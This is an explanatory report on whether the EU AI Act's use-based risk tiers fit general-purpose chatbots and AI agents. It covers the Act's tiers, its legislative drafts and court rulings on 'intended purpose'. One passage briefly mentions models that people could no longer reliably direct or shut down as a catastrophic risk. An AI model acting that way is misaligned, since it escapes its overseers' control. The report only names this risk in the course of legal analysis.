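# Do the EU AI Act's use-based risk tiers fit general-purpose and agentic AI?

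## What are the AI Act's risk tiers, and where do chatbots and agents fall?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties start in stages that run to 2028. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, which postponed the heaviest duties. The Act also binds companies outside the EU that place AI on the EU market (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

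Most of these duties depend on what an AI system is for. Heavy duties apply to a program that sorts job applications and none to a program that sorts spam, even if the two work in much the same way. This approach suits software with a single purpose, but a chatbot such as ChatGPT can do both tasks and thousands of others. An AI agent (a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools, with limited human direction) may take on such a task partway through another. People disagree about where these systems belong in the Act's scheme.

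### The four tiers

The Act treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* sorts AI systems into four levels on that basis.

The top tier consists of nine banned practices, including the use of AI to read employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ninth ban, added by the AI Omnibus, took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Unusually for this law, the ban applies to more than systems whose purpose is to make such material. A provider also breaks it if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). So a general-purpose image generator may fall under the ban even though nobody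 designed it for this.

High-risk systems, the next tier, are legal, but their providers must meet a list of requirements before selling them. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters is the standard example.

Below them are systems with transparency duties, mainly chatbots, where people must be told that they are dealing with a machine. These duties apply because such systems "imply a risk of impersonation or deceit", as Smuha explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act.

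All other systems, such as spam filters, carry no specific duties. The European Commission estimates in its Q&A that 85% of AI systems fall in this group, but that figure dates from the drafting of the 2021 proposal, before ChatGPT existed, so it is a poor guide to today's market.

The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job candidates for an employer would be high-risk and would also have to disclose that it is a machine. Nearly every chatbot has transparency duties, so the argument is over whether it also has high-risk duties.

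### Two routes to high-risk status

*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out both routes to high-risk status. One is based on the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, which cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. When an outside body must check such a product before sale, an AI system is high-risk if it is the product itself or if its provider intends it as a safety component of the product. AI that keeps a surgical robot within safe limits would qualify.

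The AI Omnibus narrowed this route. A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features for convenience or user assistance do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) add that being part of a regulated product does not by itself give an AI system a safety function. A chat assistant that explains a medical device's manual would therefore normally fall outside this route. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B of the annex, and almost none of the Act's high-risk rules apply directly to Section B products.

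The other route matters more for chatbots and office agents. Annex III is a closed list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, including credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

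To count as high-risk under this list, a system has to match a specific use within one of these areas, so a police force's spell-checker is not high-risk just because police officers use it. The list does not name chatbots or agents as such, so it covers them only when they are put to a listed use. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a new law.

A system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. Article 6(3) gives four cases: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that only converts CVs to a common format may well qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which in EU data protection law means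 processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, so a tool that scores job applicants almost certainly does not qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

### What high-risk status requires

The provider of a high-risk system must have the following in place before it puts the system on the market:

- **Risk management:** a continuing process for finding and reducing risks, including those from foreseeable misuse.
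- **Data quality:** training and test data that are relevant and representative, with checks for bias.
- **Documentation:** a technical file for the authorities, which the provider keeps for ten years, and instructions for users.
- **Logging:** automatic records of the system's operation.
- **Human oversight:** a design that lets people monitor the system and step in.
- **Accuracy:** an appropriate level of it, together with robustness and cybersecurity.
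- **Conformity assessment:** a procedure that demonstrates that the system meets all of these requirements.

For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. Organisations that use the system also have duties, such as assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

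Several of these requirements make sense only relative to a purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "performance" under the Act as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A provider can measure how accurately a tool ranks applicants for nursing posts. It is much less clear what an "appropriate level of accuracy" would be for a chatbot that also writes wedding speeches, or whom its training data should represent.

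### Models, systems, providers and deployers

The Act makes an important distinction between AI models and AI systems. OpenAI's GPT models are AI models, while the chatbot ChatGPT is an AI system. An imaginary office agent that a small software company builds on one of the same models to read a customer's mail, search its files and book meetings is also an AI system.

The GPT model on its own is a trained network that the public has no means to use. Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems, but they need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. The GPT model is also a **general-purpose AI model**, because it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can build it into many products. Under the European Commission's indicative test for borderline cases, given in its *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its training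 took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

ChatGPT is an **AI system** because it adds an interface and other software to the model. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as text, recommendations or decisions. ChatGPT and the office agent are also **general-purpose AI systems**, since they run on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. If the software company used the same model in a tool that only drafts replies to parcel complaints, that tool would be an AI system but not a general-purpose one.

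The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that people use the term inconsistently but broadly agree that an agent takes in information from its environment and acts on it, for example by calling other software. Such an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and some interface. The Commission therefore thinks that the Act's existing definitions cover agents and that the rules for systems and for models both apply. It calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

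The duties of people and organisations depend on their role. A **provider** creates an AI system or model, or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name, whether or not it charges money. A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. OpenAI is the provider of the GPT model and of ChatGPT. The software company is the provider of the office agent, and the customer whose mail the agent reads is its deployer. Someone who asks ChatGPT at home about a rental contract is neither. The law firm CMS points out in its *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) that these roles can change. In its example, a company that uses Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on a general-purpose model, for a high-risk purpose may no longer be only a deployer.

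Roles also affect supervision. Since the AI Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has had sole charge of supervising providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. Normally, the AI Office would supervise ChatGPT, and a national market surveillance authority would supervise the software company's agent.

### The rules for models

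The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal lacked. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The chapter's duties apply only to providers, not to deployers. The software company does not become a provider of the GPT model by building on it or adjusting it slightly. The Commission's indicative threshold for becoming a provider is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute.

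An extra class exists for models with **systemic risk**. The Act means by this a large-scale risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the many products that contain them. Under *Article 51*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, a model belongs in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes it from the amount of computation: any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations counts until its provider shows otherwise. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

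6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and the tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens comes out at about 10^25.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the classification with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safety measures generally do not count as such evidence, because the Commission considers that they reduce the risk without changing the fact that the model presents it. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk when it is below the threshold, and it says the model's autonomy and use of tools can be deciding factors. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks in addition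 to meeting the ordinary duties for model providers.

None of this depends on how the model is used. The European Parliament's research service writes in *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, that the Act regulates systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. The two classifications are independent, so a harmless poetry app can use a model with systemic risk, and a CV-ranking tool can be high-risk even if its model is small enough to run on a laptop.

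### When the duties apply

The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended Articles 111 and 113.

| Date | What starts |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model duties and the bans; transparency duties |
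| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. They were delayed partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management. As of December 2026, no chatbot or agent has to meet the high-risk requirements, and people still disagree about which ones will have to at the end of 2027.

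Some older products are exempt or have more time to comply. High-risk systems that reach the market before their duties start come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A chatbot that its provider rebuilds every few months will probably not stay exempt for long. For older models, FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the August 2027 deadline in the table. This deadline covers more models than it seems to, because the Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model. A release with a new name in late 2026 may therefore still legally be an old model, with until August 2027 to comply.

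### What is in dispute

The disagreement about classification is over whether a provider that offers a chatbot for everything thereby intends it for recruitment, credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) conclude that it does, unless the provider consistently limits the system or excludes high-risk uses across all its materials. Under the guidelines, an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes such uses. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point. The Act's text offers an argument against the draft's reading, because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside that purpose.

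When someone puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, it can be unclear who is responsible for compliance. Suppose a chatbot's provider has clearly ruled out recruitment, but a manager at a small firm pastes in forty CVs and asks for a ranking. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. It is unsettled whether typing a request into a chat window counts as such a change. If it does, the firm must prepare a technical file and carry out a conformity assessment for a system whose inner workings it has never seen, and the original provider need not hand over its documentation, because it ruled the use out.

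The remaining dispute is about catastrophic risk. Annex III deals largely with decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, loan, university place or visa. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that people could no longer reliably direct or shut down, might cause harm outside all of the listed uses. If the Act covers such dangers, it does so mainly through the systemic-risk rules for models, and people disagree about whether those rules are strong enough or apply early enough in a model's development.

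## Why does the Act regulate both uses and models?

The AI Act began as a law about uses, and lawmakers added the rules for models during the negotiations. The Commission proposes EU laws. The Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, then each adopt a position and work out a common text in meetings called trilogues. Their positions on general-purpose AI were far apart, and some of the designs they dropped would have settled questions that are still open.

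### A proposal without general-purpose AI

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 tied the high-risk duties to a system's intended purpose and had no rules for general-purpose AI. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety. Such laws are based on the idea that manufacturers are best placed to check their products because they know in detail how they design and make them. The proposal therefore put the vast majority of duties on providers. Users, whom the Act now calls deployers, mainly had to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. A developer whose system had no listed purpose owed none of the high-risk duties, while a company that built and sold a recruitment tool based on that system owed all of them.

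A lift manufacturer knows how its lift works and what people will do with it. The developer of a general-purpose AI model knows the model but not what each customer will use it for, and the customer, who does know, understands very little about the model. Much of the later argument was about which of them should carry the duties.

The proposal banned certain manipulative systems, but only if they were intended to distort people's behaviour. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed early that vendors could try to dodge this ban by selling a general-purpose system and leaving customers to configure it, since few vendors would admit to a manipulative intention. They compare this to stalking software that its makers sell as a way to keep track of children. They discuss only the bans, but the same weakness affects any duty that depends on what a provider declares.

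Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, argue that the Commission left general-purpose AI out of its proposal for the Act because of path dependence. The Commission had settled on sectors and intended uses in a White Paper of February 2020, and it kept that approach after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, four months later. Boine and Rolnick think the Commission had in mind statistical tools such as COMPAS, which US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, and whose harms seemed to come mostly from data. They also show that the Commission changed its definition of AI. In 2018 it described systems that take actions "with some degree of autonomy" to achieve goals, which would suit today's agents well, but by 2021 it was describing software that produces outputs for objectives set by humans. In the Commission's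 defence, GPT-3 was then mainly a tool for developers, and few members of the public had used it.

### The Council's duties for possible uses

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 led to the Act's rules for models, and it usually gets the credit for changing the law. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, and Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers realised only after its release that the Act had a significant gap. But the Council had been drafting rules for general-purpose systems since at least May 2022, and its final text is dated five days before ChatGPT came out.

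The Council's drafts moved the burden from those who put general-purpose systems to regulated uses towards those who supply the systems. An early version, Article 52a, appears as deleted text in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), a paper by the French presidency. Under that article, selling a general-purpose system did not by itself create any duties. Anyone who sold, integrated or used such a system for a regulated purpose became the provider and took on the provider's duties.

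The French presidency replaced this with duties for the original developer. If a general-purpose system "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one, its provider would have had to meet the requirements on risk management, data, documentation, instructions and accuracy. Its draft left out logging and human oversight, perhaps because both depend heavily on how the customer works. It also exempted small and medium-sized companies.

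Ministers adopted the final version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), on 6 December, according to the Council of the EU's press release *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). This version extended the duties to all of the high-risk requirements, but the Commission would first have had to adapt those requirements to general-purpose AI within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. It would have done so through implementing acts, which are secondary rules that need the member states' involvement. Providers would also have had to carry out a conformity assessment and help companies that built high-risk products on their systems.

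For general-purpose systems, the text replaced "intended purpose" with "possible use". A provider could avoid the high-risk requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. But the exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reasons to think people might misuse the system.

Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) criticised this design in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, arguing that the phrase "may be used" had two possible meanings, both bad. If the duties began only once somebody put the system to a high-risk use, they would come too late, because bias or privacy violations in the training data would already have spread into many applications. If the mere possibility of such a use triggered the duties, every generative system would be high-risk, which could lead to over-regulation. The words "possible use" point to the second, stricter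 reading.

Helberger and Diakopoulos also thought the opt-out left providers with almost no incentive to make their systems safe. That seems too pessimistic, given the good-faith condition. OpenAI could hardly have claimed it had no reason to expect anyone to use ChatGPT on job applications. Still, the text did not define "sufficient reasons", so a provider could have argued for a long time about what counted.

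They proposed a separate "general-risk" category with its own duties, and regular monitoring for systemic risks, modeled on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They also wanted regulators to examine providers' contracts, which were already creating private risk tiers. For example, OpenAI's terms at the time set special conditions for uses such as health care, finance and news, some of which the Act's high-risk list did not cover.

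*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) argues that the Council's rules were too broad and prohibitively demanding. A large model can serve some high-risk purpose in almost every listed area, so its developer would have had to manage risks across all of them, including the risks of uses nobody would attempt. The paper recommends that the law focus on concrete high-risk applications instead of the pre-trained model.

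The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) had made a similar complaint on the day of ChatGPT's release. It said broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and would cut Europe off from products that use such AI in high-risk areas. It also asked for a full impact assessment. The Council had promised one only for the implementing acts, after the law was in place.

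The definitions in the official drafts also made it hard to tell general-purpose systems from others, according to *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The Council's examples of general functions included translation and speech recognition, so a translation engine might have fallen under the same rules as ChatGPT.

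### The Parliament's duties for models

By spring 2023 the Parliament was under pressure not to exempt general-purpose AI from the Act. *Large Scale AI Models*, by the American research organisation AI Now Institute, points out that the term "general-purpose AI" emphasises that these models have no defined downstream use. Industry saw this as a reason not to regulate the models' developers, but the institute drew the opposite conclusion. In April 2023 it led a call by more than fifty experts and institutions against excluding general-purpose AI from the Act. They mainly argued that some risks arise while a company develops a model, for instance through its choice of data, and that whoever applies the model later cannot fix them. They also warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

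The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take on General Purpose AI* argued that the original developer and the company that adapts a system for a high-risk use should each carry the obligations they are best placed to meet.

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. The position shifted attention from systems to what it called foundation models. It defined these as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023).

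Under the new Article 28b, the provider of a foundation model had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check its data sources, test the model, document it for companies building on it and register it in an EU database. These duties applied regardless of how anyone used the model. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that users of foundation models had no duties under the article. They could still have some under the ordinary high-risk rules.

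This answered the AI Now Institute's main point, but Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, a law firm commentary on the May 2023 draft, predicted that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once if the rules had been in force. Boine and Rolnick still doubted that the approach would work well. They cited limits such as the unpredictability of these models and problems with benchmarks and self-reporting. More generally, they thought provisions on models were a poor fit for a law built around end uses.

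### France, Germany and Italy object

On 18 November 2023, less than three weeks before the decisive trilogue, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. The model developers Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had pressed for lighter regulation. TechInformed quotes the three governments' statement that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they wanted developers to follow a code of conduct and publish technical information on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. Under their proposal, authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches, and the binding law would cover general-purpose systems and their uses.

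There is a good argument for regulating uses. The same model can suggest recipes or rank visa applicants, and the danger lies almost entirely in the ranking. A law that regulates the ranking does not need rewriting when a new kind of model appears, and developers do not have to answer for uses they cannot see.

Developers differ, though, in how much they can see of their models' use. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can study what people ask of it, whereas a company that publishes a model for download usually cannot see how it is used. Regulation by use is also not automatically neutral. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, proposes that AI law should not favour one technical or organisational design over another without clear justification. By that standard, it would be odd to impose full duties on a dedicated CV-ranking tool and none on a chatbot that employers use for the same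 job. The argument for regulating by use also barely applies to dangers that come from a model's capabilities and are not tied to any listed use.

### The compromise of December 2023

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), its last paper before the trilogue, combined the Council's and Parliament's designs. It adopted the Parliament's regulation of models but kept the obligations limited. All providers of general-purpose models would have to evaluate and document their models and inform the companies that build on them. Providers of models with systemic risk would have extra duties. A model could be placed in this class because of its capabilities, presumed to qualify if training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or its reach, presumed to qualify once it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Providers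 could show compliance by following codes of practice.

The paper also proposed an Article Z for general-purpose systems, which continued the Council's earlier idea. If deployers could directly use a system for even one high-risk purpose, its provider would have to name the high-risk uses in the instructions and meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. Under a footnote, providers that wanted to exclude such uses would have to tell deployers about the limits and build in technical barriers, such as refusing certain prompts.

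Negotiators reached a political agreement in December. The adopted Act set the compute threshold at a tenth of the paper's figure, and it requires model evaluation only for models with systemic risk. It has no equivalent of Article Z. France, Germany and Italy did not get the law without model rules that they wanted, but the code of practice, now the main route to compliance, partly reflects their approach.

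The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* justifies the model rules on the grounds that these models form the basis for many other AI systems. This explains why lawmakers regulated models as well as their uses, but a chatbot's provider cannot tell from it whether the high-risk rules apply to the chatbot. AI agents were not part of the compromise either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the Act's approach arguably suitable for generative AI but strained by agents, because the approach assumes stable risks and clearly separate roles.

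### What the rejected designs would have settled

In the earlier example, a manager asks a chatbot to rank forty CVs although its provider has ruled out its use for recruitment. The rejected texts would have treated the provider very differently.

| Design | Would the chatbot's provider have to meet high-risk requirements? | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early Council draft, Article 52a | No, the firm becomes the provider | The duties fall on the party that knows least about the system |
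| Council, December 2022 | Yes, in adapted form, unless it excluded all high-risk uses in good faith | Disputes about good faith, and a wait for the adapted rules |
| Parliament, June 2023, Article 28b | Article 28b does not decide this | Broad duties for every foundation model, whatever its use |
| Council paper, November 2023, Article Z | Yes, in adapted form, unless it also blocked such uses technically | Compliance work for most chatbots, or filters that refuse harmless requests |

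Article 52a would have given the clearest answer on who is responsible. It expressly covered anyone who "uses" a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose, so nobody would have needed to ask whether typing a request changes the system's intended purpose. But few small firms could have met the duties, so many firms would probably have broken the rule or given up such uses.

Article Z would have settled the most about classification. Its test was what deployers could do with a system, which a regulator can check, and a provider could not have avoided it merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Filters to block those uses would have been difficult to build. A chatbot would need to refuse the manager but still help an applicant compare her own CV with a job advertisement, and the two requests can look much alike. A provider that chose to comply instead would have needed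 the adapted requirements. Both Council designs gave the Commission 18 months to write them, though the deadline in Article Z was still in brackets. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so the requirements would have been due in February 2026. The standards for ordinary high-risk systems missed two deadlines, so these rules might well have been late too.

Neither Council design for general-purpose systems would have done much about catastrophic risk, because both tied their duties to the high-risk list. Article 28b was broader and would have required providers to deal with foreseeable risks from any foundation model, even one far below today's compute threshold. But it would also have placed a heavy burden on small developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

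The rejected texts may still matter in court. A provider that disputes the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 could point out that negotiators did not adopt a proposed rule based on a system's possible uses. This is only modest evidence of the Act's meaning, because Article Z was one part of a large package and negotiators may have dropped it because it was burdensome or unfinished. The guidelines also use a different test, based on what a provider's own materials show that it intends.

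## What does "intended purpose" mean in EU product law?

The AI Act's term "intended purpose" comes from EU product law, where it has helped to decide since at least 1993 which rules a manufacturer must follow. Courts have had little chance to interpret the Act's version of the term because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They have interpreted the older version mainly in disputes over medical devices, and those rulings are the best available guide to how they might treat a chatbot.

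### Two definitions with different jobs

Under Article 3(12) of the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is what its provider means people to use it for, including the "specific context and conditions" of that use. The definition lists the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation as evidence of that purpose, but does not list how customers actually use the system.

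Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system "not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense does not require bad faith, so it includes a careful manager using a tool for a task its provider did not specify.

The test for high-risk status refers only to intended purpose. Foreseeable misuse is considered afterwards, in the risk management that providers of high-risk systems must carry out. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider identifies the risks of using the system as intended, then evaluates the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse (Article 9(2)(b)). It also evaluates any further risks that show up in data collected after the sale, and adopts measures to address the risks it has found.

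Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks applicants for nursing posts. The tool is high-risk, so if the company can foresee that hospitals will also use it to choose whom to dismiss, Article 9 requires the company to evaluate the risks of that use too. Another company sells a general writing assistant and has clearly ruled out recruitment in all its materials. It can foresee just as easily that managers will use the assistant to rank applicants, but if the assistant is not high-risk, Article 9 does not require the company to evaluate the risks.

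Even for high-risk systems, it is not entirely clear what a provider must do about misuse. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks identified in the first step, which covers only intended use. Read literally, Article 9 would require a provider to evaluate the risks of misuse but not to address them. That reading is probably wrong, because Article 9(5) refers to risks identified and evaluated under the whole of Article 9(2), and Recital 65 says providers should mitigate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It also says providers should not have to give a system extra training to address foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so. This is a significant concession for chatbots, since extra training is one of the main ways to make a model refuse a request.

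Commentators sometimes conflate the two definitions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) rightly explains that an agent's classification depends on its application, not its architecture. It then advises providers to ask what deployers will use their agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. This is prudent business advice, but the test in Article 3(12) is narrower.

### Where the concepts come from

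A manufacturer cannot make a ladder safe for every conceivable use, so it needs a definite purpose to design and test for. It must also consider that people stand on the top rung. EU product law therefore considers both intended and foreseeable use. The Commission's Blue Guide, its non-binding handbook on product rules, covers both in one section of its 2022 edition (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). The handbook dates back to 2000, according to CMS's *2022 Blue Guide*.

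EU laws differ on whether intended purpose or foreseeable use decides if a product falls under the rules. The former directive on general product safety covered "migrating products", which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019) describes as products for professionals that consumers are likely to use under reasonably foreseeable conditions. An industrial drill sold in a DIY shop would be an example. Foreseeable use by consumers could thus bring a product under the directive even if its manufacturer had designed it for professionals. If the AI Act worked this way, a general chatbot would count as a recruitment tool once its provider could expect employers to use it as one. The Council's rejected "possible use" rule would have had a similar effect.

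Medicines law has another test. Under the European Court of Justice's *Upjohn v Farzoo* (1991), a product is a medicine if its seller presents it as treating or preventing disease, or if people are meant to take it to restore, correct or modify the functions of the body. A seller therefore cannot avoid the rules just by not presenting the product as a medicine.

The AI Act's wording is closest to that of medical devices law. The 1993 directive on medical devices, as quoted in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), defined intended purpose by "the data supplied by the manufacturer" on the label, in the instructions or in promotional material. Article 3(12) of the AI Act uses nearly the same wording but adds technical documentation. Under the directive, a product's intended purpose determined whether it was a medical device and how strict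 a class it belonged to.

### How the Court of Justice has applied the test

The leading case is *Brain Products* (C-219/11), from November 2012. The Dutch company BioSemi made ActiveTwo, which records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles, for cognitive science researchers. BioSemi's website said the product was not for diagnosing or treating disease, and the company had not certified it as a medical device. Brain Products, a competitor with a similar, certified product, sued in Germany. It argued that ActiveTwo was a medical device, whatever BioSemi wrote about it, because doctors could use it for diagnosis.

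The wording of the law partly supported the competitor. One part of the definition covered products for investigating "a physiological process", without the word "medical", and ActiveTwo did that. The Court nevertheless held that a manufacturer need not certify a product it has not conceived for medical use. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) reports that the Court relied on the directive's title and its references to patients, whereas ActiveTwo's subjects were healthy volunteers. The Court also cited a recital under which general-purpose software does not become a medical device merely because someone uses it in a healthcare setting. A lawyer interviewed for Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole* (2012) thought the literal reading would have turned toothbrushes and false nails into medical devices.

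In a non-binding opinion, Advocate General Mengozzi proposed an exception to prevent abuse. A product that by its nature serves solely a medical purpose would be a medical device even if its manufacturer described it otherwise. The Court did not take up this point, so it is uncertain whether the exception exists. Mengozzi still did not want objective factors alone to determine whether a product is a medical device. William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices* reports his concern that a broader reading would make it impossible to market products for research.

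Five years later, *Snitem* (C-329/16) concerned software that Philips sold for intensive care. A doctor enters a patient's data and a proposed drug, and the software warns of contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. France required a national certificate for such software on top of the European CE marking. The manufacturers objected that member states may not obstruct medical devices that already carry the marking, so the case depended on whether the software was a medical device.

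The Court repeated that the purpose defined by the manufacturer must be "specifically medical" and that use in a medical context is not enough. But it decided whether the purpose was medical by looking at what the software did. Checking a planned prescription against a particular patient's data was a medical function because it serves prevention, monitoring or treatment. Storing records, showing the name of a generic drug and repeating the contraindications from a drug's leaflet were not medical functions. Where software has medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones need the CE marking, and the manufacturer has to identify where each module begins and ends.

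Minssen, Mimler and Mak conclude in *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device* that the manufacturer's intention is still the most important factor. They expect considerable uncertainty about health apps and virtual assistants, because some manufacturers will try to escape the rules and some patients will use products in ways nobody intended.

The Court returned to the subject in July 2026 in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), a case on blank identification wristbands for hospital patients. The manufacturer's advertising cited statistics on medication errors and claimed that the wristbands helped staff give the right drug to the right patient. A German association against unfair competition argued that this made the wristbands medical devices, but the Court disagreed. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) explains that only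 statements about a product's actual use count towards its intended purpose, not general statements about patient safety. The product must also be objectively capable of performing a medical function, which a blank wristband cannot do.

The test has two conditions, and both must hold. If a manufacturer really does not offer its product for medical use, the product is not a medical device, even if, like ActiveTwo, it is capable of such use. Some lawyers read more into the ruling than it seems to support. Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools?* (2026) says the function test works in both directions, so it also stops manufacturers from escaping the rules by not mentioning a medical purpose. Osborne Clarke likewise warns that removing medical language does not take a medical device outside the regulation.

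Courts read a manufacturer's own material from the recipient's perspective, according to Osborne Clarke, so a disclaimer is unlikely to help if the rest of the brochure would lead an ordinary reader to believe that the product diagnoses disease.

### Are chatbots that give medical advice medical devices?

This question matters for the AI Act because Annex III covers few medical uses, such as the triage of emergency patients. A chatbot that gives medical advice would normally become high-risk only through the product safety route, which applies if it counts as a medical device. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data as high-risk by this route if its intended purpose meets the definition of a medical device. Its provider would then have duties under both the AI Act and medical device law.

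*Snitem* gives the best argument that such chatbots are devices. A user types in her symptoms, her age and the medicines she takes, and the chatbot suggests a likely cause and a dose. It has used one person's data to return information for a treatment decision, much as the Philips software did. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* says a tool is more likely to be a device if it ranks possible diagnoses, recommends treatment or suggests doses. Tools that only transcribe a consultation or draft a referral letter may count as administrative.

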